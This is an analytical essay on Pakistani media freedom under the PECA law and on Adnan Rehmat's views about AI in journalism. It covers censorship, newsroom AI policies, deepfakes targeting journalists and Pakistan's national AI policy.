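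False information was also a serious problem during the four-day conflict with India in May 2025. Indian broadcasters reported that Islamabad had fallen and that India had hit a Pakistani nuclear site, while Pakistani accounts passed off video-game clips as combat footage. These cases are good evidence that falsehoods can be dangerous, but weaker evidence for PECA, which has little power over Indian newsrooms. Some of the misinformation came from accounts linked to Pakistan's own government, according to Freedom House's *Pakistan*. The government also unblocked X during the conflict, when its public-order argument for a ban should have been strongest.

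Azeem's report gives some support to the minister's point about women. Women made 58% of about 20,000 complaints to a cyber-harassment helpline, and courts have jailed men for online stalking and blackmail. But these men were convicted under sections already in the 2016 law.

The NCHR is a statutory body, so its criticism is harder to dismiss as campaigning, although it collected data with digital rights groups including Bolo Bhi, which had campaigned against the amendment. The commission described a stalemate and suggested three ways out: full repeal, better rules for applying the law, or targeted amendments. It also recommended decriminalizing disinformation.

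### The economic cost

Rehmat gave no figures when he warned about the digital economy, but others have since published some. *Firewall confusion* cites an Al Jazeera investigation that put the cost of the "firewall", an upgraded system for monitoring and blocking internet traffic, at between $72 million and $107 million. It also reports that freelance platforms warned clients that Pakistani workers might be unavailable, and that many IT firms moved to the Gulf or Southeast Asia. In January 2025 the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies and rights groups, told the prime minister that internet speeds had dropped by more than 30% and that Pakistan reportedly had the world's largest losses from internet and social media outages.

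It is hard to say how much of this damage came from censorship. Freedom House cites researchers who thought the new blocking technology probably caused the disruptions in 2024 and 2025, but officials blamed a damaged undersea cable for another disruption in September 2025. *Firewall confusion* also mentions that 1.6 million Pakistanis emigrated in 2024, but does not show that many of them left because of slow internet. Telecom companies are still investing in the industry. They bought 5G spectrum in March 2026 and began offering services that month.

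The larger risk may be to ordinary trade. Most of Pakistan's exports to the European Union face low or zero tariffs, on condition that Pakistan respects certain international conventions, including one that protects free expression. An EU envoy warned in January 2025 that Pakistan should not take this arrangement for granted. The tariff preferences were still in place when Azeem wrote. The evidence supports Rehmat's claim that the controls hurt business, but not that they have crippled the digital economy.

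### His forecast before the election

Rehmat had been more hopeful in 2023. He told Baloch there was "a limit to the state’s ability to keep people away from information". He expected a middle ground during the election campaign and thought things would "return to normal" after the vote.

The government blocked X in February 2024, the month of the general election, and kept it blocked until May 2025. It restricted the internet in Islamabad during protests in November 2024 and amended the Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act (PECA) two months later. After press reports that the government was removing its internet firewall, the IT ministry confirmed in February 2026 that the firewall was still fully working.

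The restrictions continued through 2026. CPJ reports that authorities arrested Sohrab Barkat in June over YouTube reports on protests in Pakistan-administered Kashmir, and detained Muhammad Bilal Ghauri in September over his commentary on a security appointment. PEMRA suspended Geo News for 15 days in July. New guidelines in August required journalists working for foreign outlets to get permission before reporting outside Islamabad, Karachi or Lahore, according to CPJ's *Pakistan introduces sweeping rules to restrict foreign media amid Kashmir unrest* (2026).

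PEMRA's order of 13 October 2026 is weaker evidence against the forecast, because it repeats an order from February 2023, before both the election and Rehmat's interview. It bars television channels from live coverage of explosions, shootings and terrorist attacks, and limits them to information that the authorities have verified. The rule was therefore not a new response to the election, though it had not been relaxed since.

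Rehmat was more accurate about the state's limits. VPNs let people get around the X ban, and in late 2024 the authorities dropped a threat to block unregistered VPNs, reportedly because the Law Ministry found no legal basis for it. But he wrongly treated control as all or nothing, when the state can do a lot of damage to independent reporting without cutting everyone off from it. He told Baloch that the state could not silence journalists on YouTube without shutting down the whole site. Since then it has blocked all of X for over a year and tried to remove YouTube channels one by one. Journalists on YouTube complain that their views have fallen steeply since the firewall upgrade. By the time of his 2024 column, Rehmat no longer expected governments in the region to ease their restrictions, though he did not mention his earlier forecast.

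### The reforms he proposes

In their 2026 report, Rehmat and Khattak call for an end to PECA's restrictions on speech and propose several other reforms. They do not offer a narrower definition of false information, although their main complaint about the law is that it is vague.

They want digital journalists to have the same legal rights and protections as those in print and broadcasting. This would reject the government's distinction between licensed journalists and unregulated voices, but it does not define who counts as a journalist. In 2023 Rehmat excluded YouTubers from the independent producers he praised, saying "they are just opinions". Barkat, Ghauri and the people behind the 27 channels all publish on YouTube, so a definition that excluded YouTubers would leave out many of the people who most need protection.

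Rehmat and Khattak also want a comprehensive data protection law, though Rehmat opposed the 2023 bill because of the access it would give the state to users' data. The bill was still under discussion at the start of 2026.

Pakistan already has access-to-information laws at the federal level and in all four provinces, but they are poorly enforced. One assessment found that federal bodies had published only 40% of the information the law requires them to put online. In January 2026 Punjab's information commission refused a request about spending at the chief minister's house because the applicant had not proved citizenship. Rehmat and Khattak call for enforcement of these laws and of the 2021 journalist safety laws, and they want journalists to have such protection in every province and territory.

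Their last legal proposal is a system of hotlines, emergency teams and lawyers for journalists who face harassment or prosecution. Unlike a new data protection law, it does not need parliament's approval. Reporters facing prosecution need a lawyer long before any change in the law is likely to help them. After an earlier arrest in December 2025, Barkat spent about three months in detention, with four PECA cases against him, before he got bail.

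## His views on AI in journalism

Most of what Rehmat has said on his own about AI comes from his interview with Baloch, which is on the International Federation of Journalists' website. In it, he is concerned with the media, labour and political power. He takes no position on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems act as people intend) or catastrophic risk in either the interview or the report he and Khattak published in May 2026.

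The interview is undated, but Rehmat most likely gave it in the second half of 2023, when ChatGPT had been public for about a year. He refers to the unrest of 9 May 2023 as recent and to the general election of February 2024 as still to come, and the page uses a photograph from July 2023. His general argument is clear from the transcript, but individual phrases may be unreliable. For example, "we should worry too much as some jobs will be lost" is almost certainly missing a "not", since Rehmat goes on to welcome any technology that helps journalism adapt.

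### What he expects AI to change

Rehmat thinks AI is most useful for speeding up routine work. It can find and process online material faster than a reporter, and audience data can show an outlet what information people need. He pointed to dawn.com, which publishes much that the group's newspaper and television channel do not. He also said technology could help reporters cover state policy without provoking a crackdown, though he didn't explain how. But he thinks the same tools could make an existing problem worse. Many channels already give viewers whatever they seem to want, and he said AI was helping to sustain this "more infotainment than information" model.

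He expected the "Media Only" companies, led by Dawn and Jang, to gain first because they have large audiences to protect, and he said ARY and Samaa had little reach. Adoption has not clearly followed that order. In 2025 Media Matters for Democracy, a Pakistani non-profit, offered to build AI tools for individual newsrooms under the name Sahafat.AI. Samaa Digital was the first to join, according to Digital Rights Monitor, a news site the non-profit runs. In March 2026 ARY took a majority stake in Nukta, one of the platforms that Rehmat and Khattak credit with making AI more prominent in the industry. Dawn forbids its staff to write or edit news with AI. These examples don't show which companies have benefited most, and Dawn's caution may reflect the professionalism Rehmat saw in it.

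He also had hopes for small online outlets. He thought technology was making them slightly more sustainable than they had been ten years earlier, and that their audiences would use AI to "dodge the government" and discuss what television ignores. Saga Digital AI, which presents itself as Pakistan's first AI newsroom, resembles the outlets he had in mind. Its founder, Amar Guriro, left Independent Urdu because of "too much censorship, and very little journalism", he said in The Express Tribune's *Would you trust Pakistan’s first AI-newsroom?* He started the outlet with his own money, according to CW Pakistan's *Pakistan’s First AI Newsroom Raises Questions About Trust And Journalism* (2025), so it is too early to tell whether AI can sustain such an outlet.

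The state had shown little interest in AI by then, which Rehmat thought "may not be a bad thing", because he expected officials to use it to push their own agenda. He worried most that Inter-Services Public Relations (ISPR), the military's press office, would become a "giant robot" whose material on security the media simply run. ISPR sent newsrooms typed notes when he was starting out, and he said it already creates bots and uses university students for such work. Newsrooms would have to cooperate by running its material, and many already do. According to Rehmat and Khattak, security institutions in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa make journalists rely on official statements about militant attacks, an arrangement that automation would make cheaper and faster.

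Private owners worried him too. He expected them to use AI to produce conventional news with as few journalists as possible, which would leave the industry as exploitative as before. He wanted journalists to learn AI as a professional skill and employers to pay them for it. "AI is here to help humans; humans are not here to help AI," he said. Desk jobs are probably most at risk, because sub-editors and translators draw wages for work that AI does quickly. Many district reporters already work without a salary, so replacing them would save an owner very little.

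He also worried about who builds the models. He asked whether countries like Pakistan had any part in shaping how ChatGPT uses the information available to it, and feared it would become "the electronic version of the White man" in what it tells people about other societies. He wanted Pakistani media to investigate this. His suspicion is reasonable, but he gave no example of a biased answer. A newsroom could test it by comparing chatbots' answers on Pakistani subjects.

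Elsheikh (2026), who studied the Egyptian news organisation Al-Masry Al-Youm, writes that there is plenty of scholarship on "data colonialism" but little evidence of how newsrooms in the global South deal with it in practice. Local tools may still depend on foreign companies. Media Matters for Democracy planned, according to Digital Rights Monitor, to build its Smart News Assistant on open models such as Llama 3, which is made by the American company Meta.

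### The AI chapter of the 2026 report

In their joint work, Rehmat and Khattak are less hopeful about small outlets than Rehmat was in 2023. They describe AI use in independent newsrooms as widespread but shallow, and say that when an outlet uses it well, this is usually because of individuals rather than a plan. Most tools work best in English and, to a lesser extent, Urdu, so they are less useful to outlets that publish in Sindhi, Punjabi, Pashto or Balochi. Better models may close that gap, but many of these outlets also have slow internet, old devices and unreliable electricity, which better models won't fix. This is a problem for Rehmat's earlier hope, because the neglected communities he wanted small outlets to reach include many that the tools serve worst.

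The chapter reports that 92% of respondents to a survey rated their ability to use AI effectively as low. The survey appears to be the one in *AI & Public Interest Journalism*, a study by Moaz Ahmed Bhangu for the Institute for Research, Advocacy and Development (IRADA), whose findings the chapter uses throughout. Bhangu assessed 37 independent digital platforms and found that four out of five used AI in some way, according to The PenPK's *AI, Big Tech, & Public Interest*. If each platform gave one answer, 92% would be 34 of them. That is a useful sample of small online outlets, but it isn't evidence about Geo or Dawn, and Rehmat and Khattak go too far when they generalise from it to what "newsrooms across Pakistan" want.

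Rehmat spoke at the study's launch on behalf of IMS, which had earlier announced that its Pakistani partners would map AI use in dozens of independent newsrooms (International Media Support's *Lack of enabling AI and digital rights policies hurting media freedom*). IRADA's study looks like the result of that plan. If so, IMS backed both the report and its main source on AI. IMS also planned to give selected outlets technical help with AI, so a finding that they need training suits its programme. The finding may well be right, but people's ratings of their own skills are weak evidence of how well they use a tool.

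Most respondents wanted in-person workshops for editors and reporters, and they rarely mentioned managers or technical staff. But Rehmat and Khattak recommend that donors stop funding short courses on particular tools and pay for longer, broader programmes on risk and governance, which would have to include managers. They also want outlets to share translation engines and verification databases, which is sensible for newsrooms that couldn't afford their own.

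Their account of an incident at Dawn needs correcting. In November 2025 the newspaper printed a leftover AI prompt in a business story, and Rehmat and Khattak write that this raised alerts about the absence of established protocols for AI. But Dawn (2025) had published an AI policy that January. It allows AI for research, transcription, translation and data analysis, and bans it for writing or editing news and for fact-checking. A three-member team gives staff guidance. The day after the story appeared, the editor acknowledged that someone had edited it with AI "in violation of Dawn's current AI policy" (Dawn's *Regret* (2025)). A staff member breaking existing rules is more worrying for the report's recommendations than a lack of rules would be, because the recommendations rely heavily on ethical codes.

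The day after that notice, the launch of Pakistan's first voluntary standards on AI in journalism was announced. Media Matters for Democracy had drawn them up with people from the industry. Its *Standards for AI in Journalism* (2025) tells newsrooms to treat all AI output as a draft and have a named person approve every item. Each newsroom should also appoint an "AI Editor of Record", keep a log of the tool, its purpose, the prompts or data and the human checks, and tell audiences when it has used AI.

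The standards address two of Rehmat's worries from 2023. They recommend retraining staff instead of dismissing them, and warn that most models learn from data dominated by Western content and values. Newsrooms could respond by adapting models to their own archives. But the standards carry no penalties, so an owner who wants to cut staff can ignore them. Digital Rights Monitor's *Standards for Ethical AI Use in Pakistani Newsrooms Launched at Sahafi Summit* (2025) said consultations on adopting them would begin in early 2026. Counting the newsrooms that have since appointed an AI editor or kept the logs would show whether the standards have had any effect.

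### Who would enforce the rules

Voluntary standards don't cover people outside newsrooms, who make most of the fakes that Rehmat and Khattak worry about. They ask regulators to "resist overregulation" and focus on enforceable standards against deepfakes, misinformation spread by bots and "other weaponized technologies". They want independent media to help draft the rules, and legal protection for freelancers, who often try new methods first and have the least support. Yet in much of the same report, they accuse the state of using PECA's ban on false information to silence critics.

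Their own example of a deepfake shows how hard this is. In November 2025 an X account called PakVocals posted what it called a leaked video of the journalist Benazir Shah dancing in a London club. Someone had put her face on footage of an Indian actress, according to Asia News Network's *AI deepfakes*. The account apologised but left the video up, and another account soon posted a second fake. Soch Fact Check found several doctored videos and images, and concluded they were meant to discredit her.

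Shah pointed out that the information minister, Attaullah Tarar, followed PakVocals (Dawn's *Info minister takes notice of ‘fake’ video of journalist Benazir Shah*). Tarar condemned the video and promised action. Shah thanked him but refused to bring a case under PECA, because that would "lend legitimacy" to a law and an agency that had harassed journalists. She asked the government to scrap both and then consult on a law that would protect journalists (The Express Tribune's *Benazir Shah targeted in deepfake, Information Minister vows action* (2025)).

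Rehmat and Khattak mention the video in their chapter on women journalists but leave out her refusal, the part most relevant to their proposal. They partly address the problem it raises, since they want PECA's restrictions on speech removed, and giving independent media a part in the drafting could produce narrower rules. But they don't define a deepfake or say who would enforce the standards, and "other weaponized technologies" is about as vague as the wording they criticise in PECA. If Rehmat was right in 2023 that ISPR creates bots, the authorities would also have to enforce the rule on bots against the military.

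The two demands can be reconciled, though the report doesn't do so. A law could cover only realistic fakes of an identifiable person, exempt obvious satire, allow only the victim to complain and leave the decision to an ordinary court. Such a law would have helped Shah and given officials little to use against a critic. It would do much less about political fakes that harm no particular person, such as invented battle footage. For those, Rehmat and Khattak would have to choose between a broader law and more reliance on fact-checkers.

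The National AI Policy, which the cabinet approved on 30 July 2025, does not supply the missing details. IMS had earlier complained that Pakistan's lack of an AI policy left independent media without protection. The policy is mainly a plan for growth, with money for start-ups and research, a national computing network and training for 200,000 people a year. *National Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Ministry of IT & Telecom, 2025) lists a drafting committee with members from government, universities and the technology industry, but none from a newspaper, broadcaster or journalists' union.

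The important part of the policy for journalists is a planned AI directorate. Dawn's *Governing AI* says it would issue guidelines on "disinformation, data breaches and fake news", and notes that the policy never mentions PECA. UNDP's *Digital Governance and the Social Contract* notes that the policy mentions human rights only twice and the constitution not at all. The Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani advocacy group, concluded that the policy had no enforceable safeguards and so left room for monitoring and censorship (The News' *Pakistan’s AI policy lacks enforceable safeguards to protect rights* (2026)). Such a directorate could easily lead to the overregulation that Rehmat and Khattak fear.

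In May 2026 they called the policy "dormant". In October a minister told the Senate that the government had promised $1 billion for AI by 2030, but he described its main development programme as "upcoming" (Radio Pakistan's *Govt implementing national AI ecosystem, Senate informed* (2026)). A month earlier, IANS's *Pakistan lacks resources, mechanisms to achieve its ambitious AI plans* (2026) said the council meant to oversee the policy did not yet exist. IANS, an Indian agency, was relaying another outlet's report, so this needs confirmation.

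### Interviewing, verification and editing in late 2026

Rehmat told Baloch that some jobs would go but that people would still have to interview sources, verify what they say and edit the story. He compared journalism done without people to the guidebooks that Pakistani students use to cram for exams. In the 2026 report, he and Khattak are more cautious about how long people will be needed. They want to keep AI out of sensitive editorial decisions "until verification systems are legally and professionally robust", which implies that the restriction could end.

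Editing has changed the most of the three tasks. Dawn's business story shows that AI was doing a sub-editor's work even where the rules forbade it. The American technology site Ars Technica had a similar failure in February 2026, when it retracted an article because an AI tool had invented quotations from a real person, again in breach of a written policy (Ars Technica's *Editor’s Note* (2026)). Shahzeb Jillani, who directs the Centre for Excellence in Journalism in Karachi, told Dawn that Pakistani media organisations were "quietly adapting AI tools". Because they are doing so quietly, it is hard to know how many stories AI has edited without leaving a prompt in the text.

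Newsrooms still insist that a person is responsible for the result. JournalismPakistan's *AI Transparency and Editorial Use Policy* (2026), last updated in November, allows AI-assisted material but requires editors to review it for errors and bias. *Our policies*, from the international outlet Coda Story, is stricter and states that AI "does not make editorial judgments". Rehmat's claim therefore works better as a rule about who is responsible for a story than as a description of who does the work.

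Pakistani journalists disagree about using AI for verification. Dawn bans AI fact-checking, while Media Matters for Democracy designed its Smart News Assistant partly to check information against reliable sources. One journalist writing for Digital Rights Monitor thought AI could support verification on a scale newsrooms have never had, but warned that handing over too much judgement would weaken the habit of checking. Some automation is attractive because there is so much material to check. The fact-checking project iVerify Pakistan analysed 1,026 doubtful claims in two years and verified half of them in depth (Center for Excellence in Journalism, *Can Facts Survive AI?*, 2026). Software can quickly find the original of a doctored video, but someone still has to call the hospital or the police station when no record is online.

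Rehmat's case is strongest on interviewing. Dawn's list of permitted uses includes transcription and translation but not talking to sources. AI can now hold a spoken conversation, so the obstacle is no longer mainly technical. But a witness to an enforced disappearance takes a serious risk by speaking at all, and is more likely to speak to a reporter they know than to a program whose recordings may be stored abroad or reach the state.
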